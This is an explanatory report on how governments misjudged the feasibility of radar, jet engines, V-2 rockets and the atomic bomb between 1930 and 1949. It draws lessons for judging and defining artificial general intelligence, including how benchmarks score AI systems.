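# Why states misjudge the feasibility of decisive technologies, and what that predicts for AGI

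## What it means to judge a technology feasible

Governments have to judge new technologies before anyone has built them. Between 1930 and 1949 the leading powers judged whether radar, jet engines, long-range rockets and the atomic bomb were feasible, and several of them judged badly. Some people thought each of these was a decisive technology, one that could by itself change who wins a war or who dominates afterwards. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016), a committee convened by the Japanese navy concluded in March 1943 that neither the United States nor Germany could complete an atomic bomb during the war, but American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August 1945.

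Governments now face a similar judgment about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed the atomic bomb as a reference case for such technologies. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he points out that all five major powers of the Second World War attempted to build one, which makes the episode something like a natural experiment. He compares it to another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land, and warns against reading it as a map.

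### Four questions

A state considering a decisive technology has to judge whether it is possible in principle, meaning that known science does not rule it out at any price. It also has to judge what the technology would cost, whether it could be ready in time to matter (in wartime, usually before the war ended), and whether and when a rival could build it. This report calls a state's estimate of what it could build itself an own-side judgment, and its estimate of what another state could build a rival estimate.

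The answers come apart easily. The Japanese committee correctly suspected that the United States was working on a bomb, and its guess that Japan would need ten years looks reasonable given how little Japan had achieved by 1945. It went wrong on how fast the Americans could move. Other mixtures of right and wrong answers:

- The British MAUD committee judged correctly in July 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, and put the cost of the plant at $20 million. The American plants for the same kind of bomb cost more than forty times as much, by Ord's reckoning.
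- The physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could do it without turning the United States into "one huge factory". He was right that it would take an enormous industry, but at its peak the project used only about 0.4 per cent of American GDP.
- Germany's V-2 rocket and Me 262 jet fighter both worked. They also drained resources from proven weapons and arrived late, and the gains did not make up for the loss, as *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* argues.
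- American officials after 1945 knew better than anyone that a Soviet bomb was possible. Their intelligence analysts still expected it about four years later than it came.

Cost and timing also depend on each other, because spending more speeds up development. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before. Ord likens a government's position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only a high enough bid wins anything. A government that doubts a bomb is possible will spend too little to get one. Pessimism about one's own prospects therefore tends to confirm itself, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether it was mistaken.

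### Why the price of a bomb was so uncertain

The physics of the atomic bomb explains why its cost and timing were so much harder to judge than its possibility. In fission, which the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938, a neutron (one of the particles in an atom's core) splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons. If each split sets off more than one other, the result is a chain reaction. Several physicists independently saw that possibility within weeks of the news. But natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element with different weights. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that suits a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so separating the two took a whole new industry. A bomb could also be made from plutonium, an element that a nuclear reactor makes out of uranium-238 and that chemists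 can extract, but nobody had isolated any before early 1941. The cost of a uranium bomb thus depended on the product of two unknowns, the critical mass (the least material that sustains a chain reaction) and the effort of separating each unit of it. Estimates of the critical mass alone ranged from tens of tons in 1939 to "a pound or two" in 1940.

### Errors in both directions

In what follows, "underestimate" and "overestimate" refer to feasibility, not to the number of years a technology will take. A forecaster who overestimates the years a rival needs is therefore underestimating how feasible the technology is for that rival.

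| | Underestimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Own-side judgment | The state thinks it cannot build the technology in time, or at a bearable cost, when it could have | The state thinks it can, and the technology fails, comes too late or costs more than it returns |
| Rival estimate | The rival succeeds sooner than expected | The rival succeeds later than expected, or never |

Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. A state that overestimates what it can build is left with bills and half-finished hardware, but if it underestimates, it builds nothing, and the error comes to light only if another state with comparable means succeeds. Estimates of a rival's progress can eventually be checked against evidence such as a test or a captured laboratory, though this may take years. Alex Bollfrass, who studied American, British and German archives on Cold War nuclear programmes, reported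 in Good Authority that since the 1960s underestimates of other countries' progress had been ten times as common as overestimates.

### Wrong forecasts and bad decisions

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, gives the example of a general who puts his chance of winning a battle at 70 per cent and then loses. He may have misjudged or had bad luck, and a single battle cannot show which. The usual remedy is to score many judgments together, checking whether generals won about seven in ten of the battles to which they gave 70 per cent. The decisive technologies of 1930 to 1949 supply perhaps a dozen judgments, most of them with no probability attached. That is too few for this method, so we have to rely more on the reasoning behind each judgment.

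Forecasters can also lean to one side on purpose. Analysts of Soviet forces in the Cold War often hedged towards the worst plausible case. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, they did so because an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while they believed an overestimate would bring only over-insurance. Fear of a German bomb was a key motive for both the British and the American atomic programmes. Germany never came close to having one, so both countries overestimated their rival, but acting on the fear was defensible because underestimating Germany could have meant losing the war. Overestimates can also do harm. Bollfrass gives the example of Iraq in 2003, where an exaggerated picture of its weapons led to an unnecessary confrontation.

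Knowing how things turned out makes it hard to judge any of this fairly. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people a story about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. He, or in some versions his physician, decided to go ahead. Participants read either that the operation succeeded or that it failed, then rated the decision. The decision-maker had the same information in both versions, yet participants rated the choice about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations lower after a failure. The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among those who said that outcomes should not count.

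Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch distinguish it from hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one could have seen it coming, and treat the two as independent. Hindsight bias makes the American bomb look inevitable in 1943, when its largest plants were still years from delivering, and outcome bias makes the Japanese committee's members look foolish for doubting it. The choice of cases adds a further distortion. Bollfrass notes that public inquiries look for failures and leave routine competence unexamined. He calculates that British and American estimates of other states' nuclear progress were right well over 90 per cent of the time.

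A fair account judges officials by what they could have known when they decided, and judges the forecast by what happened. This is stricter than judging officials by what they believed. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes analysts who put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. They had detailed reports from inside a German chemical works that pointed to a much larger Soviet programme than they assumed, but they preferred prewar geological figures on Soviet uranium, which seemed like harder data. The forecast was wrong, and the analysts were partly to blame because they already had evidence against it.

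A forecast can also come close on timing while misjudging the obstacles, or the reverse. Many American physicists guessed that the Soviet Union would need five or six years to build an atomic bomb, which was closer than the ten to twenty years that General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, usually gave. But the historian Michael Gordin finds in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the obstacles Groves named, such as scarce uranium and ruined industry, did the most to slow the Soviet builders. Groves had not counted on Stalin's readiness to force the whole economy to overcome them. The physicists' guess was closer partly because they underestimated those obstacles.

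### What counts as AGI

Gordin also complains that few postwar forecasters said what they were forecasting. "Having the bomb" might mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or holding a stockpile. Because they left this vague, experts could say "five years" in 1945 and again in 1947 and 1949 without feeling they had contradicted themselves. Gordin observes that theirs was an easier question than the one about AGI, because the Americans were watching a single adversary and already knew the details of the technology.

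The working definition of AGI given above, AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, does not remove the difficulty, because "most" and "as well as" are matters of degree. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) divide intelligence into ten faculties, including reasoning, memory, learning and social cognition. They propose to test AI systems on tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and plot where each system ranks among them. A system with an uneven profile might beat nearly everyone at reasoning but fall below the median at learning new things, and people would have to decide whether to call it AGI.

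*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. Newer models have overtaken both, so the figures matter mainly as an example of a scale with no obvious threshold. Researchers also disagree over what the scale should measure. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts two schemes. Morris and colleagues (2023) sort systems by how well they perform and treat each as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to that two-way split and grade breadth in five steps.

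The loose use of "AGI" has practical effects. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) criticised both for giving no definition, test or threshold. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent when the surrounding software preserved the model's reasoning between steps.

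A demonstration is an event that settles whether a technology works. The atomic bomb's came in July 1945, with the first American test, but there may be no such event for AGI. A government therefore has to ask how much intellectual work AI can do, how well and at what cost. It can be right that AGI, as it defines the term, has not arrived and still badly underestimate the systems it has to deal with. For the same reason, a forecast about AGI can be scored only if the forecaster named a capability and a date.

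### Candidate explanations and the cases

One explanation for why informed governments got these judgments wrong is a blocked advice channel, meaning that scientific findings did not reach anyone who could commit money and people. If that caused an error, somebody inside the state, or in touch with it, should have had the right answer at the time. For example, Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee in 1941, had the MAUD report and filed it away without showing it to his scientists.

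Secrecy may also explain why states misjudge feasibility. It hides one state's progress from another and stops officials of the same state from pooling what they know, so it should distort estimates of rivals' programs more than judgments of a state's own. Gordin also found that Americans with more access to atomic secrets tended to expect the Soviet bomb later than those with less access, and were further from the truth. Ord adds that the fact that a bomb could be built was among the most valuable secrets of the war, since a government that knew it could invest without fear of losing everything.

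Official scepticism, the tendency of ministries, armed services and their advisers to discount unproven technologies, would produce a different pattern. Most errors would be underestimates, and officials would have made them despite having the evidence. The German rockets and jets already count against this as a general account. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes an American military that, since 1945, has often expected too much of new weapons too soon. It cites Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

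Estimates of rivals can also suffer from mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons as we do and has the same limits. Steury shows that CIA analysts in 1947 estimated when the Soviet Union would have the bomb by assuming that Soviet work would proceed at the American pace.

The cases on which these explanations have to prove themselves are, in rough order of date:

| Years | Who judged what | The judgment | What happened |
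|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s–1940 | Several powers, on radar | Whether radio could detect aircraft usefully and in time | Radar supported Britain's air defence in 1940 |
| 1930s–1944 | Germany, on jets and rockets | That both would repay their cost | Both worked, late and at great expense |
| 1939–1942 | Britain and the United States, on the atomic bomb | Feasible, and by 1942 worth a huge effort | Two bombs used in August 1945 |
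| 1939–1945 | Germany, on the atomic bomb | Worth moderate support and no more | No bomb |
| 1942–1943 | Japan's navy, on the atomic bomb | Beyond every country during the war | Wrong about the United States |
| 1941–1945 | The Soviet Union, on the atomic bomb | Low priority after the German invasion, revived from 1943 | First test on 29 August 1949 |
| 1941–1945 | Britain and the United States, on Germany | A German bomb was a real danger | Germany had none |
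| 1946–1949 | The United States, on the Soviet Union | Most probably mid-1953 | The Soviet test came about four years earlier |
| 1973–2026 | Governments, on AI | How far it would go, and how fast | Still open |

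## Radar, jet engines and rockets, 1930–1944

In the early 1930s British air planners expected enemy bombers to reach their targets whatever the defenders did. Their best means of early warning was a set of concrete mirrors that gathered the sound of approaching engines. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* notes that an aircraft could fly another 15 km while its sound travelled to the mirror.

In 1934 A. P. Rowe, who worked in the Air Ministry's scientific research department, read its files on air defence and concluded that hardly anyone had done real research on the subject. He warned his director, Harry Wimperis, that unless science provided some new method, Britain was "likely to lose the war if it started within the next ten years" (quoted in Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*). In November Wimperis asked the Secretary of State to set up a committee of outside scientists.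 The Tizard Committee, led by Henry Tizard, a chemist who ran Imperial College in London, first met in January 1935. Its members included the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett.

### From a death ray to Daventry

Inventors regularly offered the ministry a death ray. Rowe later recalled, in a book that Radar Pages quotes, that the ministry had promised £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards, and that nobody had claimed the money. Wimperis wanted a proper answer, so according to Penley's *Early Radar History*, he had Hill estimate how much radio energy would injure a person, then sent the estimate to Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the Radio Research Station at Slough. (In the Radar Pages account, Wimperis simply put the question to Watson-Watt.) Watson-Watt passed the problem to his assistant Arnold Wilkins, who remembered having to calculate how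 much radio power it would take to heat eight pints of water from 98 to 105 degrees Fahrenheit at a distance of several kilometres. Wilkins guessed that the water stood for a pilot's blood. No transmitter could produce nearly enough power.

Wilkins also knew that Post Office engineers had noticed passing aircraft disturbing their radio reception. Watson-Watt's reply therefore ruled out the death ray and raised the "still difficult, but less unpromising problem of radio detection" (quoted in UKSSDC's *1935*). On 12 February he followed it with a memo, *Detection and Location of Aircraft by Radio Methods*. Staff at the Slough station already measured the height of the ionosphere, the electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere, by timing the echoes of radio pulses. They could also find the direction of distant thunderstorms from their radio noise. Watson-Watt proposed to use both techniques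 on aircraft. This would work only if an aircraft returned a strong enough echo, so he and Wilkins calculated the echo's strength by treating the metal wing as an aerial about half a wavelength long. The result was so favourable that Watson-Watt worried they had made an arithmetic error.

Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran the air force's research and development, liked the idea but wanted to see an echo first. The ministry proposed a grant of £10,000 on condition that a demonstration succeeded.

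The test took place near Daventry on 26 February 1935, two weeks after the memo. Watson-Watt and Wilkins drove a van to a field near the BBC's 10-kilowatt short-wave transmitter, and Rowe observed for the committee. Their receiver was one the National Physical Laboratory had made for studying the ionosphere. They set up two aerials to cancel the transmitter's direct signal, so anything left on the screen had to have come by another route. A Heyford bomber then flew back and forth through the beam at 5,000 feet. The BBC's wavelength of 49 metres was about twice the bomber's wingspan, close to the best ratio according to the memo's calculation. According to the Science Museum Group's *Storage box for radar apparatus used by R Watson-Watt in 1935*, the trace moved when the bomber was eight miles away.

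The test could settle the matter cheaply because the only serious doubt was whether the echo from an aircraft would be strong enough to pick up. Transmitters, receivers, cathode-ray tubes and the pulse method all existed, and researchers at Slough used them every day. A borrowed transmitter, an old receiver and one bomber could answer the question in a morning. Dowding had also said beforehand what would convince him, so there was little to argue about afterwards. The cost of a uranium bomb depended on two unknowns that no test this cheap could settle.

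Bawdsey Radar's *The Daventry Experiment* (2024) overstates the result when it says the two men "proved that radar as an air defence system would work". The BBC's transmitter sent a continuous wave, so the test could not measure the aircraft's distance, and it did not measure height or direction either. Watson-Watt's group worked out how to measure all three over the following year, first at Orfordness on the Suffolk coast and from 1936 at nearby Bawdsey Manor. It was also unclear whether fighter pilots could use the information. The RAF tested this from 1936 in interception exercises at Biggin Hill, which Tizard had pressed for, and controllers learned to steer fighters towards bombers using reports that were always a little out of date.

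The ministry funded each step. In December 1935 the Treasury gave £60,000 for the first five stations, and in 1937 it approved a chain of twenty. By 1939 the Chain Home system was operating along the coast at frequencies of 20 to 50 megahertz, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2024). The network was working less than five years after the question about a death ray.

The popular story that Watson-Watt invented radar also gives him too much credit. The German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device for detecting ships by radio echo in 1904, and by 1935 researchers in the United States, Germany, France and the Soviet Union were all working on radio detection. In a lecture abstract reprinted in IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015), the astronomer Robert Hanbury Brown, who had worked on radar during the war, credits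 Watson-Watt above all with applying the invention to an urgent problem, the air defence of Britain.

### Tizard and Lindemann

The committee split over priorities. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and a close friend of Winston Churchill, joined in the summer of 1935 at Churchill's urging. He wanted the committee to give radar equal standing with two other ideas, which were to hang small bombs from parachutes in the path of enemy aircraft and to detect engines by their infrared radiation. Tizard, Hill and Blackett thought neither deserved as much effort as radar. Lindemann would not accept being outvoted and took his complaints to Churchill, who sat on a separate air defence committee of politicians and officers. In the summer of 1936 Hill and Blackett resigned, and the Air Minister dissolved the committee and re-formed it without Lindemann.

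Lindemann favoured radar, and in June 1936 he brought Watson-Watt to Churchill to complain that the Air Ministry was moving too slowly. Many readers came to believe he had opposed it after the novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow made his quarrel with Tizard famous in *Science and Government* (1961), a set of lectures on scientific advisers. David Zimmerman's *Britain's Shield* (2001) rejects that reading, as does R. V. Jones, a physicist who had been Lindemann's student. The two sides differed over what else deserved money, and Tizard's judgment on that held up better, since the RAF tried aerial mines in 1940 and 1941 and got very little from them.

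Tizard also mattered because he quickly brought laboratory findings to people who could fund them. The Air Ministry had appointed him, Rowe worked in the ministry and served as the committee's secretary, and Dowding controlled the research budget. With so few steps between the laboratory and the budget, findings could win support even though officers were often sceptical in the 1930s. When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, he preferred to take scientific advice through Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, and Tizard lost most of his influence.

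### Germany and Japan

Germany recognised early that radar was feasible. Rudolf Kühnhold, who directed the German navy's signals research, was experimenting with it by 1934, and by 1938 German firms had built a set called Freya that detected aircraft at 100 km or more on a wavelength of about 2.4 metres. Freya was mobile and gave a sharper bearing than Chain Home. In December 1939 German radar detected a formation of RAF Wellington bombers off Heligoland in time for fighters to shoot down about half of them.

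However, the German air force had only eight Freya radar stations in service when the war began. It was preparing for short campaigns in which its own bombers would attack, and it had no defensive network like Fighter Command's to use the radar's information. German radar was weakest at very short wavelengths. In Britain, John Randall and Harry Boot built their first cavity magnetron, a valve that produces powerful radio waves only centimetres long, in February 1940. It allowed aircraft to carry radar precise enough to produce a rough map of the ground. German specialists had largely given up on such waves, some of them because they expected waves that short to glance off an aircraft like light off a mirror. They discovered their mistake in February 1943, when a British bomber carrying a magnetron crashed near Rotterdam.

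Each side also misjudged the other's radar. In 1939 General Wolfgang Martini, the German air force's head of signals, sent the airship *Graf Zeppelin* along the British coast to listen for radar. The crew expected sets like their own and did not recognise Chain Home, which transmitted on wavelengths of around 12 metres. Jones recounts in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978) how hard it was to persuade British colleagues that Germany had radar at all. An anonymous German had told them so in the Oslo Report of November 1939, and a British radar expert saw the aerial on the wreck of the *Graf Spee* soon afterwards. Many still doubted it until 1941, when photographs showed Freya aerials on the French coast. In both countries people assumed that foreign radar would resemble their own, an almost literal case of mirror-imaging.

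Japan's military was slow to see the value of its own scientists' work. In the mid-1920s Hidetsugu Yagi and Shintaro Uda at Tohoku University designed the directional aerial later used on rooftops worldwide, and their colleague Kinjiro Okabe improved the early magnetron. By 1939 Japan Radio Company, working with the navy researcher Yoji Ito, had a magnetron that produced about 500 watts at a wavelength of 10 cm, roughly what Randall and Boot got from theirs the next year. Japanese officers showed little interest. One objection was that a ship sending out radio waves gives away its position, which mattered to a navy that trained hard for surprise attacks at night. Serious work on radar began only in 1941, after Ito had visited Germany and learned how far other countries had advanced.

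In a well-known story, Japanese officers found the word "Yagi" in captured British notes at Singapore in 1942 and had to ask a prisoner what it meant. Japanese radio engineers have told the story themselves and traced it to notes that a British radar operator had kept. Yagi was Japanese, and his antenna research had already been published in English, but Japan had no one in a position like Tizard's to connect the university and the navy.

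### Jet engines

Frank Whittle, a young RAF officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. His design was a turbojet, a kind of gas turbine. A compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor, then rushes out of the back and pushes the aircraft forward. According to Whittle (1945), the Air Ministry replied that the practical difficulties of developing a gas turbine were too great. The firms he approached that year mostly agreed.

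This was a reasonable inference from the turbines of the day, which were heavy and wasted most of their fuel, but the experts were judging an engine for a power station, and Whittle's made sense only in flight. He thought it strange that everyone took the low efficiencies for granted, and he had reasons to expect better in the air. According to NASA's history of its Cleveland engine laboratory (NASA, 2023), he saw that cold air at high altitude makes the engine more efficient, that the aircraft's own speed helps to compress the air, and that the turbine needs only part of the energy, leaving the rest for thrust.

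The ministry resisted the jet engine for much longer than it doubted radar. In 1936, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), the ministry examined Whittle's design again, decided the engine would never have military value, and let him spend six hours a week on it at a private company, Power Jets. That October it refused the company a research grant. Whittle's first engine ran in April 1937 and cost about $30,000, or some £6,000, less than the ministry had offered for radar within weeks of hearing of it. The government then put in $5,000. Its director of scientific research did not accept that the engine was practical, or pay for one that could fly, until 1939.

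Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why radar moved so much faster. Whittle's test was harder to arrange, since he lacked the equipment to try the compressor, burner and turbine separately and had to build the whole engine at once. The result was also less clear, because the engine ran but delivered less thrust than he had hoped, and an improved version broke apart during testing in 1938. But the larger difference was probably that the ministry had gone looking for radar because it had a problem with no solution, whereas Whittle was offering to replace piston engines that were getting better every year. In Germany Hans von Ohain, a physics student with the same idea, found a patron in the aircraft builder Ernst Heinkel. His first engine ran in March 1937, after eleven months and about $20,000, and a Heinkel aircraft made the first jet flight on 27 August 1939. Even so, the German general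 staff, expecting a short war, saw no reason to hurry new technology in 1940.

### The American verdict of 1940

In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards calculated that a jet flying at 250 miles per hour, the highest speed anyone then envisioned, would burn about four times as much fuel as a piston engine with a propeller. He saw "no prospect whatsoever" of practical value, even for military purposes. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter in a NASA history of the Langley laboratory, finds his analysis sound but his assumptions wrong, chiefly that an aircraft turbine would have to be as massive as those in blast furnaces. The jet's fuel disadvantage also shrank as speed rose. Engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government body for flight research, accepted Buckingham's conclusion for most of two decades. One of them, Eastman Jacobs, did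 not order a recalculation for aircraft flying at 500 miles per hour until 1939.

The most often quoted verdict came in June 1940, when a National Academy of Sciences committee that included the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán concluded that gas turbines were hardly feasible for aeroplanes, mainly because of their weight. Piston aircraft engines weighed about 1.1 pounds per horsepower. The committee estimated that a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower, even at the higher temperatures engineers hoped to reach soon, and thought that existing materials could not close the gap.

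Whittle's engine flew on 15 May 1941, eleven months after the committee's estimate. It weighed 623 pounds and drove a small Gloster aircraft at 334 miles per hour with 850 pounds of thrust. At that speed the thrust is equivalent to roughly 750 horsepower, so the engine weighed less than a pound per horsepower. The committee was wrong by more than a factor of ten about a kind of engine that had already flown in Germany when it made the estimate.

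The Navy had asked the committee, now usually remembered for calling the jet engine impossible, whether gas turbines could drive ships. Its report, *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), was encouraging on that question. According to *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (Simpson and Sawyer, 1950), the committee recommended after almost two years of study that the Navy build and test one, and the Navy signed a contract for a 3,500-horsepower unit in December 1940. A ship's engine has to run for years and burn little fuel at low speed. Simpson and Sawyer remark that 500 hours was an acceptable life for an aircraft turbine but not for a ship's. The committee considered flight only in passing, and correctly found that a turbine designed for ships wouldn't fly.

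The remark also fitted what American officials already believed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Vladimir Pavlecka, an engineer at the aircraft company Northrop, took a jet design to the Army and the Navy in 1940. A Navy commander asked him how he expected to fly fire-spitting aircraft off wooden carrier decks, and the Army's engineers called the idea nonsense. The two services did give Northrop a contract in June 1941, but it was for a much harder engine that turned a propeller, and they paid only for building its compressor.

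### How secrecy slowed the Americans

By then General Hap Arnold, the head of the Army's air forces, had seen the engine in England. Both NASA histories date his visit to April 1941, before the aircraft had flown, which contradicts the magazine's story that he attended a demonstration flight and asked where the propellers were. Seeing the engine was enough for him to arrange for the plans, and then an engine, to go to the United States, where General Electric was to copy it. The company's specialists in superchargers, the compressors that feed air to piston engines, stayed doubtful even with the engine in front of them. One of the British engineers recalled that the Americans would not believe it "until we pushed the button and showed this thing running".

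The British had insisted on the highest secrecy, and Arnold enforced it against American researchers. NACA had set up a committee on jet propulsion in March 1941 under William Durand, who was 82. Vannevar Bush, then chairman of NACA, kept the makers of piston engines off it because they had an interest in the existing product. He brought in makers of steam turbines, who favoured the axial compressor, which has many rows of blades like those in their own machines. Whittle had used a centrifugal compressor, a single spinning wheel that flings air outwards, because it was much easier to build. The committee could not know this, and all its projects ran into trouble with their compressors. At Langley, Jacobs worked until early 1943 on a hybrid of piston engine and jet, unaware that turbojets had flown in two countries. An Army general who asked to test the new American jet in NACA's wind tunnels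 was refused.

The first American jet, the Bell XP-59A, first flew at Muroc Dry Lake in California on 2 October 1942, a little over two years after the Academy's committee had dismissed the idea. General Electric built its engines as copies of Whittle's. In testing it reached 404 miles per hour, no faster than good piston-engined fighters. No American jet fighter reached mass production before the end of the war.

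Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, blames NACA's committee structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology. The NASA history gives more weight to secrecy and to the engine experts' habit of thinking in small improvements. Each explanation fits a different period. Before 1941 the problem was mostly disbelief, since nothing stopped an American from making Whittle's calculation. After April 1941 Arnold knew that a jet engine was feasible, but secrecy kept this from the engineers who could have used it.

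In October 1941, when the United States already had the Whittle engine, Arnold wrote that in thirty years of aviation he had seen too many inventions that were going to revolutionise everything, so he was enthusiastic but "not super-enthusiastic". This caution would have served him well with most new inventions, but it was a weaker basis for judging a specific engine when a working example was available. Arnold seems to have recognised this, because he conceded in the same letter that everything pointed towards the turbine.

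### The rocket that could not exist

The British found German rockets harder to judge, because they could not order a test of a rival's weapon. Reports of a long-range rocket reached London from late 1942. In March 1943 hidden microphones caught two captured German generals talking about one. The chiefs of staff asked for an inquiry, and Churchill gave the job to his son-in-law Duncan Sandys, a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply. Photographs of Peenemünde, a German test station on the Baltic, soon showed large objects that looked like rockets.

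Sandys and Jones, who by now ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, thought they were rockets. At a meeting of the Cabinet's Defence Committee on 29 June 1943, Lord Cherwell argued that they were probably dummies the Germans had put up to draw attention away from something else, perhaps a pilotless aircraft. Churchill had Jones answer him point by point. The ministers accepted that the danger was real enough to act on, and in August nearly 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde. Cherwell still doubted that a rocket of the reported kind was practical.

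The experts who supported him had wrongly assumed that a German rocket would burn solid fuel, as British military rockets did. Those rockets held cordite in a steel case, which had to be thick enough to withstand the full pressure of the burning fuel, so a bigger rocket needed a heavier case. Specialists at the Ministry of Supply therefore calculated that a rocket able to carry a warhead from France to London would weigh sixty tons or more and need an enormous launcher. Nobody could find such a launcher in the photographs. The sceptics concluded that there was no rocket, and those who believed in one expected it to carry a warhead of five or ten tons.

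The German rocket, later called the V-2, burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. Pumps forced these from thin-walled tanks into a small combustion chamber, so only the chamber had to withstand high pressure. The rocket weighed about 13 tons and was launched upright from a simple metal table. In Britain, an oil company engineer named Isaac Lubbock understood this kind of design. He had been running a liquid-fuelled motor under contract to the Ministry of Supply, which also employed the solid-fuel specialists. His work did not figure in the debate until the autumn of 1943, and even then the specialists resisted it. In this case, the ministry's own rocket experts blocked the advice.

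Cherwell's second argument was better than his first. He held that a rocket would be an absurdly expensive way to deliver a ton or so of explosive, so sensible Germans would not build one. He was right about the expense. Jones replied that the Germans might find the rocket irresistible whatever it cost, because no other weapon had as much romantic appeal.

The argument ended once the British had wreckage to examine. In June 1944 a test rocket strayed from Peenemünde and broke up over southern Sweden, and the Swedes let the British have the remains. Another came down beside the river Bug in Poland, where the resistance hid it, took it apart and loaded the important pieces onto an RAF transport aircraft that landed at night in late July. Captured documents and prisoners from Normandy supplied the remaining information. By the end of August Jones had the rocket's weight and its one-ton warhead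 about right. On 7 September Sandys told the press that the Battle of London was over, except possibly for a few last shots, and the first V-2 to hit London fell on Chiswick the next evening.

The British wrongly assumed that the V-2 burned solid fuel, which led them to err in both directions. Some concluded that such a rocket was impossible and so underestimated Germany. Others accepted that the rocket was real but believed it carried a giant warhead. Officials at first forecast thousands of casualties from each hit and planned to evacuate much of London. In fact, somewhat more than a thousand V-2s reached Britain and killed about 2,700 people, between two and three per rocket.

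### What Germany got for its money

Germany was right that the V-2 rocket could be built but misjudged its value. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes the rocket's development as a step-by-step improvement of known technology. For example, when test rockets kept exploding from the heat of re-entering the atmosphere, engineers packed glass wool between the explosive and the outer skin, and 70 per cent then survived to detonate on the ground. Late in the war, factories were making more than 600 rockets a month.

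Sources disagree about whether Germany spent more on the V-2 than the United States did on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Ord states that it did, but gives a figure only for the Manhattan Project, $1.83 billion. Popp and colleagues put the V-2 at 2 billion marks and the Manhattan Project at 2 billion dollars. At the 1940 exchange rate they give, 2.5 marks to the dollar, the V-2 cost about $800 million, or 40 percent as much as the bomb. Because the German economy was also less than half the size of the American one, Popp and colleagues conclude that the two projects were about equally heavy burdens on their countries. Ord's statement may be right relative to the size of each economy, but in absolute terms it looks wrong, unless he was counting more than the V-2.

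The V-2 programme was under way long before June 1942, although Popp and colleagues also write that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, started it only after becoming convinced that month that a German atomic bomb was futile. Michael Neufeld's *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), the standard account, traces the programme back to 1932, when the army took on the young engineer Wernher von Braun. The army and air force opened Peenemünde in 1937, at great expense, and the army's commander gave the rocket high priority in 1939. Hitler cut its share of steel the next year but began to support it in August 1941. The first fully successful launch was on 3 October 1942, and Hitler approved mass production that December. The decision to mass-produce the rocket did come after June 1942, but the October launch is enough to explain it. The two programmes were also never close rivals for money, since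 the whole wartime nuclear effort cost around 10 million marks.

The launch of October 1942 proved that a rocket could carry a ton nearly 200 km, as its engineers had promised, but it couldn't show whether the weapon was worth building. In July 1943 von Braun and his superior, Walter Dornberger, showed Hitler a film of the flight. Hitler gave the rocket top priority, apparently without anyone comparing its cost with that of the alternatives. The German air force's V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft, carried a warhead of about the same size for a small fraction of the cost. Together, all the V-2s that Germany fired carried roughly as much explosive as RAF Bomber Command could drop in one or two heavy raids. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the effort spent on V-weapons in the last year and a half of fighting could have produced 24,000 fighter aircraft.

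According to Popp and colleagues, some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers worked on the V-2 programme, and a third of them died. Neufeld attributes only about half of the deaths in the Mittelbau-Dora camp to rocket production, since prisoners there also did other work. Even by his lower figure, more people died making the V-2 than were killed by it in Britain.

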